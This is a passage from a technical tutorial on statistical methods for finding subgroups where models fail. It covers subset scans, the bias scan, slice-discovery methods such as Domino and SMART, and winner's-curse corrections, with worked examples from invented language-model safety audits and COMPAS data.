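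Suppose the invented audit covers five languages, and the evaluator expects 2% of prompts to fail in each. Each language's priority is its ratio of observed to expected failures, and the score is the expectation-based Poisson score from the previous section, c ln(c/B) + B − c.

| Language | Expected failures | Observed failures | Ratio | Score of this language and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
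| Khmer | 10 | 18 | 1.80 | 2.6 |
| Swahili | 20 | 33 | 1.65 | 6.1 |
| Hindi | 30 | 33 | 1.10 | 4.3 |
| Spanish | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 1.9 |
| English | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The best set is Khmer and Swahili, with a score of 6.1. Swahili alone scores 3.5. None of the other 26 sets, such as Khmer and Hindi without Swahili, can score higher than 6.1.

To see why, take Khmer and Hindi, which together have 51 failures where 40 were expected, for a score of 1.4. The evaluator could drop Hindi, leaving 18 failures and 10 expected, or add Swahili, giving 84 failures and 60 expected. Averaging these two options with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same 40 expected failures as the original set but 57.6 observed ones, because Swahili has a higher ratio than Hindi. The average therefore scores higher than the original set. The score is also *quasi-convex*, meaning that an average of two points never scores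 higher than the better of the two. At least one of the options must therefore score at least as well as the original set. In this example both do, with 2.6 for dropping Hindi and 4.3 for adding Swahili. The same argument applies to any set that skips a value with a higher ratio than one it includes.

Neill proved that Kulldorff's score also has the property. For 97 postal codes in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the shortcut found the best set in about 0.04 seconds, while scoring every set would have taken more than 10²⁰ years. But the best set may combine places at opposite ends of the county, so Neill limited the sets to places near one another. This version detected simulated outbreaks two days sooner than existing methods. An evaluator can set similar limits, such as allowing only adjacent age groups to be combined.

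### Alternating between attributes

The shortcut finds the best set of values for one attribute. *Fast Multidimensional Subset Scan for Outbreak Detection and Characterization* (Neill and Kumar, 2012) extends it to several. The *multi-dimensional subset scan* finds the best set of languages while holding the sets for all other attributes fixed, then does the same for topics, and so on. When no change to a single attribute raises the score, it starts again from randomly chosen sets.

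Each step is exact, but the whole search can still miss the best subgroup. Suppose the evaluator expects 10 failures in each of these four cells and observes the following numbers.

| | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 40 | 10 |
| English | 10 | 30 |

Swahili medical prompts have the highest score, 25.5. A search that reaches English legal prompts, which score 13.0, will stop there because changing only the language or only the topic lowers the score. A search that starts with all four cells, which together score 23.0, will also stop there. If all starting sets of values are equally likely, one start in three leads to the best subgroup. Ten random starts would all miss it 1.7% of the time, though a search with more attributes may have many more points where it stops before reaching the best subgroup.

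*Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (McFowland, Somanchi and Neill, 2018) states that alternating does not guarantee the best result, but that searches with several random restarts come close to it with high probability. An incomplete search lowers power but does not raise the false alarm rate, as long as the evaluator searches the simulated audits in exactly the same way. Giving the real audit more restarts than the simulated ones would make the p-value too small.

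Neill and Kumar tested their scan by adding artificial outbreaks to real emergency department records. When an outbreak affected only children and the elderly of one gender, the scan detected it more than a day sooner than a method that ignored these attributes. A search over single values or age ranges would miss a subgroup like "children and the elderly".

### The bias scan

The examples so far assume the same expected failure rate for every prompt. Zhang and Neill (2017), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, introduced the *bias scan*, which gives each record its own expected probability. They designed it for tools that predict a probability, such as a borrower's risk of default, to find subgroups whose predictions are systematically too high or too low.

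The null hypothesis is that every prediction pᵢ is correct. The alternative is that, within one subgroup S, the true odds are q times the predicted odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). With q equal to 2, a predicted probability of 1% becomes about 2%, and one of 50% becomes 67%. Multiplying odds, unlike multiplying probabilities, never gives a result above 100%. To find predictions that are too low, the scan uses the score

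score(S) = the maximum over q > 1 of [k ln q − Σ ln(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ)]

where k is the number of failures (or defaults, or new offenses) in S, and the sum covers all its records. For 300 prompts with 18 failures and a predicted probability of 2% each, the best q is 3.1 and the score is 8.0.

*Subset Scanning for Event and Pattern Detection* gives a way to sort languages that still finds the best set when predictions differ between records, where sorting by the ratio of observed to expected failures may not. For a fixed q, the score is a sum of contributions, one from each language. A language with more failures than expected contributes positively when q is below a certain limit and negatively above it. The best set for that q is therefore all the languages whose limits are above q. As q rises, languages drop out in order of their limits, so the evaluator again has at most five sets to score.

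Zhang and Neill calculate the p-value with a *parametric bootstrap*. This is the simulation from the previous section, except that they draw each record's outcome using that record's predicted probability. A prompt with a predicted failure probability of 10% therefore fails in about 10% of the simulated audits.

They also offer a *complexity penalty*, which lowers a subgroup's score according to how many values it includes for each attribute. An attribute adds no penalty if the subgroup includes only one of its values or all of them. In the language example, a penalty of one point per value would reduce the score for Khmer and Swahili from 6.1 to 4.1, still ahead of Swahili alone at 3.5. A penalty of two points per value would put Swahili alone ahead.

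Descriptions can become unwieldy without such a penalty. Mulang', Ogallo and colleagues (2021), in *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets*, scanned the records of 337,078 patients with osteoarthritis of the knee, about 4% of whom had joint replacement surgery. Surgery rates were unusually high among patients aged 55 to 64 who lived in any of three regions and belonged to any of five of the nine employment categories. To make such results easier to interpret, they look for the smallest change to the description that makes the subgroup no longer unusual.

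### Evidence for the bias scan

Zhang and Neill compared the scan with lasso regression, which picks out a few combinations of attributes by setting most of its coefficients to zero. They generated data with four attributes of six values each and multiplied the odds by about 4.5 for 100 records. Both methods had a false alarm rate of 5%. The lasso detected the problem more often when all 100 records shared one combination of two or three values. The scan did better when the problem was spread over several related combinations. With eight combinations of three values, for example, the scan detected the problem about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%. The scan also found 75% of the affected records on average, compared with 35% for the lasso, and 80% of the records it reported were affected, compared with 45% for the lasso. These spread-out problems had exactly the shape that the scan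 searches for, so it may do less well on irregular ones.

They then converted the COMPAS scores of 6,172 defendants into predicted probabilities of reoffending and scanned the data. The scan found large errors related to prior offenses. After adding prior offenses to the predictions, they scanned again and found two more subgroups.

| Subgroup | People | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
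| More than five prior offenses | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |
| No prior offenses | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
| Women charged with misdemeanors, with a COMPAS score of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% |

The p-value was below 0.005 for the young men and 0.035 for the women. The complexity penalty had already simplified both descriptions, from four attributes to two for the men and from five to three for the women. This lowered the subgroups' scores only from 28.6 to 24.5 and from 17.0 to 16.0. Still, the list of COMPAS scores for the women looks partly due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why the predictions would be wrong for scores of 3 and 6 but not for 4 and 5. The evidence that the tool overestimates risk for some women charged with misdemeanors is stronger than the evidence for those five specific scores.

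A significant subgroup can also matter in practice. In a set of credit records, the scan found 825 borrowers with a predicted delinquency rate of 90% and an observed rate of 79%. They included 470 of the 496 borrowers the model ranked as riskiest. Correcting their odds would have reduced their number in that group from 470 to 286.

Zhang and Neill repeated such scans with several types of model and data, holding out half of each data set. In the held-out half, the subgroups they found had errors in the same direction, but smaller. This is expected, because a subgroup that ranks first among a million candidates usually scores high partly by luck. The p-value accounts for this luck, but the failure rate observed in the searched data does not, so an evaluator should estimate the rate from held-out data.

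### Comparing matched subgroups

The bias scan compares outcomes with predictions, so it can miss a difference between two groups of people. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) addresses this with the *Conditional Bias Scan*. The auditor names a class of interest, such as Black defendants, and the scan looks for the subgroup within it whose treatment differs most from that of similar people outside the class. For example, it would compare Black women with non-Black women rather than with all defendants.

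The main new step is to estimate what would happen to each member of the class if membership made no difference. The auditor first predicts the probability a of belonging to the class from a person's other attributes. The auditor then fits a model of outcomes to people outside the class, weighting each by a/(1 − a) so that those who most resemble members count most. In a safety evaluation, the class could be Swahili prompts. If 80% of prompts on some topic are in Swahili, each prompt on that topic in another language gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The auditor uses the fitted model to calculate expected probabilities for the Swahili prompts, then runs the subset scan as before. The p-value comes from a permutation test, which shuffles data instead of drawing outcomes from predictions.

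Boxer and colleagues tested the method on 100 data sets with real COMPAS attributes but artificial outcomes, adding a bias to one random subgroup in each. They measured accuracy as the number of people in both the true and the reported subgroup, divided by the number in either. All four versions of the scan were more accurate than two existing methods, GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost, except in some tests where the bias affected the entire class, in which the older methods did about as well. As in Zhang and Neill's simulations, the artificial biases had the form the scan assumes, and Boxer and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may not.

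The results also depend on the definition of fairness. Versions of the scan that compare predictions for people with the same outcome, for example by false positive rate, flagged subgroups whose true risk was higher even when the predictions were accurate. The version that compares outcomes for people with the same predicted probability did not flag these subgroups.

On the real COMPAS data, the scan for false positives flagged Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled 44% of Black men as high risk, compared with 19% of other men. Among all defendants who did not reoffend, the figures were 42% for Black defendants and 20% for others, so narrowing the subgroup to men widened the gap only from 22 to 25 percentage points. A scan for less informative labels found that, among men with at most five prior offenses and a high-risk label, those aged 25 and over reoffended less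 often than younger ones. A comparison of whole age groups had hidden this difference.

If the method's model of the expected outcomes is wrong, the scan may locate the wrong subgroup, and Boxer and colleagues warn that errors in the permutation test could also make it miss real biases.

### Scanning safety results

The bias scan was designed to check predictions, but an evaluator can use it to look for failures that the known difficulty of the prompts does not explain:

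1. Choose the attributes to scan and their values without looking at the new model's failures.
2. Predict each prompt's failure probability from its known difficulty, for example from earlier models' results on the same prompts.
3. Search for the subgroup with the highest score, using a fixed complexity penalty and number of restarts.
4. Calculate the p-value with the parametric bootstrap, repeating the same search on every simulated audit.

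For example, earlier results might show that 100 of the 300 prompts with 18 failures have a failure probability of 10%, and the other 200 have a probability of 1%. The subgroup's score would then fall from 8.0 to 1.4.

If the new model fails more often than its predecessors on every kind of prompt, the scan may report most of the audit. That result is useful, but it doesn't show where the new model is weakest. To find out, the evaluator can multiply all the predicted odds by one factor so that the total number of expected failures matches the observed total. The evaluator must then make the same adjustment in every simulated audit.

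The evaluator must also decide which attributes to use in the predictions. If the predictions already account for the new model's failure rate in each language, the scan can't flag a language by itself, just as Zhang and Neill's second scan could no longer flag prior offenses. It can still flag a combination such as medical questions in Swahili.

Prediction errors are the main threat to controlling false alarms, because underestimating a topic's difficulty will make it look like a failure mode. Running the scan on several earlier models, with each model's predictions based on the others, would show how often this happens.

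### Applications to language models

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a subset scan of a language model's safety results with a controlled false alarm rate. The closest work either scans something else or tests combinations differently.

*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) applied a subset scan to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. It searched for a set of sentences and a set of internal units whose activations differed from those for normal text. The result could help detect false statements, but it doesn't describe the prompts or users for which a model fails.

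Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, gave 13 open models 10,000 invented Indian personas and asked the models to answer questionnaire items about each one. They then tested 738 pairs of user attribute values, such as a gender identity and a sexual orientation, aiming for a family-wise error rate of 5%. The outcomes were traits the models attributed to people, not safety failures, and the method tests every pair instead of searching for the best subset.

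Rahul and colleagues' main finding also matters for subset scans. Many audits call a combination special if it does worse than each of its attributes alone, but two separate effects can produce this result by adding up. On artificial data with no true interactions, testing this criterion against shuffled identity labels produced an average of 66.1 false flags per data set. Their method, which compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects, produced 0.09. When they rounded the artificial answers to a questionnaire scale, however, their method produced at least one false flag in about 20% of data sets, well above the intended 5%.

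The same confusion can arise in a safety scan. Suppose the failure rate is 2% for most prompts, and Swahili and medical topics each double the odds of failure. Swahili medical prompts then have a failure rate of about 7.5%, or roughly 23 failures in 300. A scan with an expected rate of 2% everywhere would give them a score of about 14. The flag would be correct, since their failure rate is higher, but it would not show that the combination raises the rate beyond the separate effects of language and topic. To test for that, the evaluator has to include those separate effects in the predictions.

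*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measured false alarms in audits of a language model, though for wrong answers rather than unsafe ones. Its procedure tests a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question requires a long chain of lookups. It compares each property's effect with the effects of randomly shuffled copies, then uses held-out examples to check the properties that pass. In audits of Claude Haiku 4.5, the procedure confirmed six patterns in a task designed to contain one, and none on two public benchmarks.

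When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, their procedure confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of audits, depending on the audit's design. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with the same held-out check did so in 1.4% to 1.6%. Low power was a bigger problem. With 115 to 160 examples per audit, their procedure reached 80% power only when the error rates inside and outside a subgroup differed by 36 to 47 percentage points. These audits tested at most 41 properties, so a subset scan of hundreds of thousands of candidates in an equally small evaluation would probably miss all but extreme failure modes.

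## Finding subgroups that nobody listed in advance

A subset scan can only return combinations of attributes that someone recorded, so it can miss groups that no tag describes, such as questions about suddenly stopping a medicine. In machine learning, *slice discovery* methods look for these unlabeled groups, and each subgroup they propose is called a *slice*. A useful slice has many errors and is *coherent*, meaning that a single idea describes its members.

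Scanning clusters of similar prompts can find some unlisted subgroups, but it searches only windows chosen without looking at the failures. Most slice-discovery methods use the errors to form the groups. This makes them more flexible, but most don't control false alarms, so a slice they find is a hypothesis that still needs a test on held-out data. The early methods were designed for models that classify images or rows of a table. To apply them to a chat model, an evaluator can use the judge's pass or fail verdict in place of a right or wrong classification.

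### Searching combinations of recorded features

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced Slice Finder, which needs recorded features but chooses the combinations itself. A slice is a list of conditions, such as "the language is Swahili and the topic is medicine". Slice Finder measures how much worse the model does inside the slice than outside by the effect size

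φ = √2 × (L₁ − L₀) / √(V₁ + V₀)

where L₁ and L₀ are the average losses (error scores) inside and outside the slice, and V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the individual losses. For passes and failures, L is the failure rate r and V is r(1 − r). The search works as follows:

1. Divide numerical features, such as prompt length, into ranges, and list every slice with one condition.
2. Set aside the slices whose effect size is below a chosen threshold.
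3. Test the others for statistical significance, starting with the largest, and report those that pass.
4. Add one condition to each slice not yet reported, skipping any new slice that lies inside a reported one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has found the desired number of slices or has none left to try.

The significance test is Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, and a method called alpha-investing limits false alarms as the tests accumulate.

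In the invented audit, the model failed on 20% of medication prompts and 1.5% of the others, an effect size of 0.62. A slice with a 6% failure rate, when other prompts fail 2% of the time, has an effect size of 0.21. Chung and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 in some of their experiments. To reach it, the slice would need a failure rate of about 12% if other prompts still failed 2% of the time. An evaluator looking for rare failures should therefore set the threshold much lower.

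Slice Finder is also biased toward broad slices. In the earlier example, a model failed on 14% of prompts from women under 25 and 2% of prompts from everyone else, including older women. With a threshold of 0.15, Slice Finder could report "women" and would then never test "women under 25". The evaluator has to break down each reported slice to see where the failures are.

Chung and colleagues tested the search by mislabeling half the examples in random slices of artificial data and US census data. Slice Finder located these slices more accurately than a decision tree, which can't return overlapping slices because it divides the data into separate groups. Ordinary clustering, which ignores errors, did much worse. Its clusters had an average effect size of about zero, since examples that look alike are not necessarily equally hard.

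### Clustering prompts and errors together

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, addressed this by using the errors in the clustering itself. Domino first turns each example into an embedding, using a model that can embed images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every example belongs to one of several hidden slices. For example i, let zᵢ be the embedding, yᵢ the correct label and ŷᵢ the label that the classifier predicted. The fitting procedure looks for the slices that maximize

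Σᵢ ln Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(zᵢ | slice j) × [P(yᵢ | slice j) × P(ŷᵢ | slice j)]^γ

The first factor is the slice's share of the data. The second is high when the embedding lies near the slice's center, and the factors in brackets are high when the example's correct and predicted labels are common in the slice. The analyst chooses γ, which sets how much the errors count, and when γ is zero, the errors have no effect.

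For a chat model, an evaluator could replace the factors in brackets with the probability of the observed pass or failure. Suppose two slices of equal size have failure rates of 50% and 2%, and the embedding of a failed prompt is ten times as probable in the second slice. With γ at 0, the prompt belongs to the second slice with probability 10/11, or 91%. With γ at 1, the weights are 1 × 0.5 and 10 × 0.02, so the prompt belongs to the first slice with probability 0.5/0.7, or 71%. With γ at 10, it almost certainly belongs to the first slice, as would most other failures, whatever their topic. If γ is too low, the slices are coherent but contain few errors, and if it is too high, they group unrelated errors together. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) describes γ as hard to tune.

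Finally, Domino describes each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the most common class, and searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting contained a known weak slice that was rare in the training data, had many wrong labels, or broke a misleading correlation that the classifier had learned. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice. But for slices of photographs that broke a misleading correlation, grouping the photographs by correct and predicted label worked better than the mixture model.

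Domino missed almost two-thirds of the slices it was meant to find. Every setting had a real weak slice, so the tests don't show how convincing Domino's output looks when there is none.

### Having a language model propose hypotheses

A third approach starts from the description. Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, built SMART Testing, in which a language model carries out four steps:

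1. Read a description of the task and data, and propose groups for which the model is likely to fail, with reasons.
2. Turn each proposal into a rule that picks out rows of the data.
3. Compare the model's accuracy on those rows with its overall accuracy, and drop the proposals that the data do not support.
4. Write a report on the results.

In an example with medical records, the language model proposed that predictions would be worse for elderly patients and for patients with several illnesses. Accuracy for elderly patients, defined as those aged 72 or over, differed from the average by 19 percentage points. For patients with two or more other illnesses, the difference was under three points and the p-value was 0.90, so SMART dropped that group.

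Proposing a few plausible groups requires far fewer tests than searching every combination. When Rauba and colleagues added meaningless columns to five real data sets, Slice Finder and similar search methods used many of them in their slices, while SMART avoided them. On new prostate cancer records, a logistic regression model's accuracy in SMART's top slice differed by 37 points from its accuracy on the remaining patients, compared with 26 points for the best search method. Without step 3 the difference was only 17 points, so the language model's guesses alone did worse than the best search method.

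SMART also missed fewer problems in simulated data where Rauba and colleagues had made predictions worse for certain subgroups. With one affected subgroup, SMART missed none, while SliceLine, a successor to Slice Finder, missed 25%. With three, SMART missed 38% and SliceLine missed 70%. However, the only features were gender, race, age, income and education, which any language model would suggest. A language model might not suggest the subgroups that developers also fail to anticipate.

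SMART works on tables with meaningful column names, and the paper leaves text for future work. A language model can easily propose that a chatbot fails users who have already stopped their medication, but the evaluator then needs a tagger to find prompts from those users. The proposals are also often wrong. Madras and colleagues found that, without a procedure to control false discoveries, patterns proposed by language models typically had false discovery rates between 40% and 95%.

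*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) used language models' wrong answers to compare such prompting with clustering. The questions were school mathematics problems labeled by skill and exam questions labeled by subject. A skill or subject counted as a known failure pattern if the model got at least a third of the questions in it wrong. The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asked what they had in common. Another method, IntegrAI, clustered embeddings and had a language model describe the clusters.

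A language model then scored how well the best description matched each known pattern, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. Across seven combinations of model and question set, simple prompting averaged about 3.6 and IntegrAI about 2.9. Descriptions that scored 4 were generally detailed enough to use, and those that scored 3 often left out something important. These results suggest that evaluators should try simple prompting before building a clustering system. But the score doesn't penalize false patterns, so a method could do well by proposing many descriptions, even if most were wrong.

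### Newer methods and how well they suit chat models

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) have a person guide the search. The person labels a few examples as belonging to a slice or not, and a classifier learns to recognize the slice from these labels. The program then selects the examples with the least certain predictions for the person to label, and the cycle repeats. The experiments used Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, and represented each comment by the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

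For a slice called "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels, or 2%. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels, about 8%. Labeling examples the classifier was uncertain about worked better than labeling random ones. Slices with distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, but classifiers for "disagree" and "sad" sometimes improved little with up to 1,000. A slice like "users in distress who never say so" would probably also be difficult to learn.

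These accuracies measure whether the classifier recognizes members of the slice, and for a rare slice it could score well by always answering "no". The experiments also used slices that people had already defined, so they don't show that the method can find a new one. But the method works on text, so an evaluator who has read three failures about stopping medication could use it to find the other prompts on the subject, including those the model handled safely.

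Two more recent methods come from computer vision. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of proposing hypotheses and applies it to models that locate objects in images. A language model suggests difficult conditions, such as "bicycle at night", partly from general knowledge and partly from captions of the images. A second model scores how well each part of an image fits the condition, from 0 to 1. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if the error rate rises with this score.

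Their benchmark had about 12,000 images, in which experts had defined 21 slices for object detection. Of the ten examples that GH-ESD ranked highest for each slice, an average of 73% belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags. GH-ESD proposed 102 slices, 74% of which resembled a real one, while HiBug2 proposed 3,666, 36% of which did. Tags such as "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't express a relation like "bicycle partly hidden by a person". Prompts contain similar relations, such as whether a user is asking about their own overdose or a friend's.

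The benchmark made false alarms less likely than they would be in practice, because its creators had corrected every error outside the defined slices. An ordinary evaluation has many scattered errors that can form patterns by chance. The standard version of GH-ESD can also produce false alarms because it scores a hypothesis by the steepest rise in any window of examples, and one of many short windows may rise steeply by chance. A version based on rank correlation performed about as well, even with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure applied, and seems safer. A language model could score prompts in the same way, but the experiments covered only images.

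*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) looks for the cause of errors inside the model. It requires a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size, and then uses only those concepts to predict the class. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the predictions, clusters the misclassified examples by their predicted values for these concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that best explain which examples belong to it.

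On four data sets with known weak slices, CB-SLICE usually found them more accurately than Domino and other methods. In one data set, the classifier distinguished land birds from water birds, and most water birds in the training data appeared against water. The model got about 80% of land birds on water right, so the background probably doesn't fully explain why it classified some land birds as water birds. CB-SLICE linked one group of these errors to the concept "medium size", which in this data set applied to water birds 94% of the time.

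Chat models do not have such a layer of labeled concepts, so CB-SLICE cannot be used on them directly. The CB-SLICE paper is more useful for its evidence that descriptions written by a separate model can be wrong. Konforti and colleagues found that Domino's description of one slice of women's faces included "man".

### Whether people draw correct conclusions from slices

Most of these experiments measure how well a method recovers slices that the researchers already know. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slices help people reach correct conclusions. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino, four from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and four random samples of errors as a baseline,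 for a total of 60 slices.

The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each slice. For each slice, a participant looked at 20 photographs with the model's errors marked, described a group on which the model seemed to do badly, selected the photographs that fitted the description, and rated how hard the description was to write. This produced 180 hypotheses.

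Johnson and colleagues then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description, whether or not the model had made an error on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photographs of the same object. They left 44 hypotheses out of this analysis because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each. Of the other 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct.

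| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Average number of photographs fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Participants found the slices from both Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and more of the photographs fitted their descriptions. The two methods scored almost equally on these measures of coherence, even though Domino led to many more correct conclusions.

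Coherence did not predict correctness for individual slices either. Among hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot slices, the correlation between how many photographs fitted a hypothesis and whether it was correct was only 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

The likely reason is that these methods search for errors, so they can select a group's errors and leave out most of its correct answers. Suppose a model misses 30% of airplanes both in fog and in clear weather, and the data include 100 foggy photographs of airplanes. A slice might contain 18 of the 30 foggy photographs with errors and only two of the 70 without. The slice is coherent, since all 20 photographs show fog, and the model fails on 90% of them, so a participant would naturally but wrongly conclude that fog causes the errors.

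Participants also often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three people gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. One colleague's description of a slice is therefore only one of several possible hypotheses, and asking two or three people and testing each distinct answer is worth the effort.

The study was small and used photographs of familiar objects. Reading twenty long conversations would take much longer than looking at twenty photographs, and the conversations' common feature could be harder to see. The percentages also depend on the required gap of 20 points, although Domino did best at every threshold Johnson and colleagues tried.

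### Groups built from failures

A cluster made only of failures has a failure rate of 100%, so that rate can't show whether similar prompts fail unusually often. If 5% of the prompts in the invented audit are about travel, and travel is no riskier than other topics, about 10 of the 200 failures will be about travel. A clustering method may well group them, and a language model will accurately describe them as "questions about travel". The evaluator can avoid mistaking travel for a high-risk topic by calculating the failure rate across all 500 travel prompts, which is about 2%, the same as in the whole audit.

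Evaluators cannot make that count if membership depends on the response. *ProbeLLM* (2026) includes the model's output and the judge's verdict in the embeddings, so its clusters reflect how the model failed as well as what the prompt asked. This can help developers sort failures by cause. But a new prompt cannot be assigned to such a cluster until the model has answered it, so the evaluator must first describe the cluster in terms of prompts alone.

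Methods that analyze passes as well as failures can still pick out groups that look bad by chance. On the two public benchmarks where Repantis and colleagues confirmed no pattern, SliceLine returned groups with high error rates. The shuffling test for cluster scans also works for these methods. If shuffling the pass and fail labels often produces slices with failure rates as high as the original's, the original slice is weak evidence of a failure mode.

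The search must run again from scratch on each shuffled data set, because clusters fitted to the real results will tend to suit those results better than shuffled ones, even if the clusters reflect only noise. *FailureScope* (2026) used 1,000 shuffles to check that its clusters reflected real similarities in which models failed which tasks, but it kept the clusters fixed and only recalculated how well separated they were.

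### Descriptions that do not fit

Readers of an audit see a description of each slice rather than the prompts in it, so the description has to be accurate. To check it, the evaluator can mix prompts from inside and outside the slice and ask someone to mark those that fit the description, without showing that person the responses or which prompts came from the slice.

Suppose a slice has 60 prompts and 12 failures, a rate of 20%, and its description is "questions about stopping a medicine". The rater finds that 45 of the 60 prompts fit the description, and so do 155 prompts elsewhere in the audit. If the model failed on 9 of the 45 and 4 of the 155, the failure rate for questions about stopping a medicine is 13/200, or 6.5%. This may still be worth reporting, but it is less than a third of the slice's rate. The slice's higher rate may be due to something the description leaves out, or to chance.

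The evaluator next collects new prompts that fit the description, using the same source as the original audit and without looking at responses, and then measures the failure rate on them. Prompts written to resemble the known failures would be a poor substitute, because they may share features that the description doesn't mention. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) follows a similar principle when comparing two versions of a model. A language model uses one set of prompts to write a hypothesis about how the two versions' responses differ, and a blind test then checks it on responses to other prompts from the same cluster. A further test on other clusters shows how far the difference extends.

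Even an accurate description can be hard to apply. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people descriptions of a language model's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 of them became better at predicting when it would fail. But for questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they matched the questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. If two raters often disagree about which prompts fit a description, the evaluator should rewrite the description before measuring anything.

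### Slices that change from run to run

Many clustering algorithms begin with random choices, so their results depend on the *seed*, the number that determines those choices. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that write medical notes, reports that the same set of errors formed 17, 20 and 21 clusters when only the seed changed. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.67 and 0.81 for each pair of runs. Across 24 combinations of other settings, the number of clusters ranged from 17 to 54. One group of 111 errors about allergies and medication split into smaller groups under all but one of these combinations.

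The choice of embedding can matter as much. When Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the mixture model and changed only the embedding, the share of the top ten photographs that belonged to the true slice changed by up to 23 percentage points.

An evaluator can measure stability by repeating the search with different seeds, embedding models and numbers of clusters, and with random parts of the data left out. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) did this for short texts, comparing its original clusters with 100 new sets for each kind of change, such as using 80% of the data. The results varied little once there were more than about ten clusters. But an average over all clusters can hide one that keeps changing, so it is better to track each slice separately. If the original slice has 60 prompts, the most similar slice in a new run has 50, and 44 are in both, the overlap is 44 of 66 distinct prompts,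 or 67%. A slice that usually has a much lower overlap depends heavily on the settings, and the evaluator should not report its exact size or boundary.

Stability alone is not evidence of a failure mode. Travel prompts may form the same cluster in every run because they use similar words, even if the model handles them well. A slice that appears in only one run can still lead to a correct hypothesis, since a written description applies to the same prompts whatever the seed. The evaluator should record every run and every description taken from it, because rerunning the search until something alarming appears makes a chance finding more likely.

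## Testing a subgroup that the data suggested

A search usually ends with a candidate subgroup that has a high failure rate, such as "questions about stopping a medicine". The evaluator can't run an ordinary significance test on the same data, because the search chose the candidate for its high failure rate there. Suppose an audit covers 100 groups of 100 prompts, and the model's true failure rate is 5% in every group. The worst group will have about 11 failures on average. In an exact test at the 5% level, ten or more failures are significant, and the worst group reaches ten in 94% of such audits. With 100 new prompts, the same group would average five failures and reach ten only 2.8% of the time.

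The gap between 11% and 5% is *selection bias*. When the selected group is the one that ranked highest, statisticians call this bias the *winner's curse*. The size of the bias depends on how much the groups really differ. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for quantities chosen using the data and counted how many contained the true value.

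| What the data selected | No real differences | Medium differences | Strong differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest of many measurements | 0.9% | 78% | 89% |
| A group from a regression tree, which divides data by outcome | 36% | 89% | 91% |
| Two clusters to compare | 37% | 86% | 91% |

When one group performs far worse than the others, the search will rank it first regardless of noise, so the result needs almost no correction for selection. Weak candidates need the most correction, and a broad search returns many of them.

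### Collecting new prompts

The easiest remedy is to write down the subgroup's rule, the reference rate and the test, then collect new prompts that fit the rule. The search can use all the old data, and every new prompt tests the chosen subgroup. Detecting a rise from 2% to 6% takes 131 new prompts, the same number as for a subgroup chosen in advance. An evaluator who follows up five candidates has to correct for five tests, for example with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but not for the thousands of subgroups in the search.

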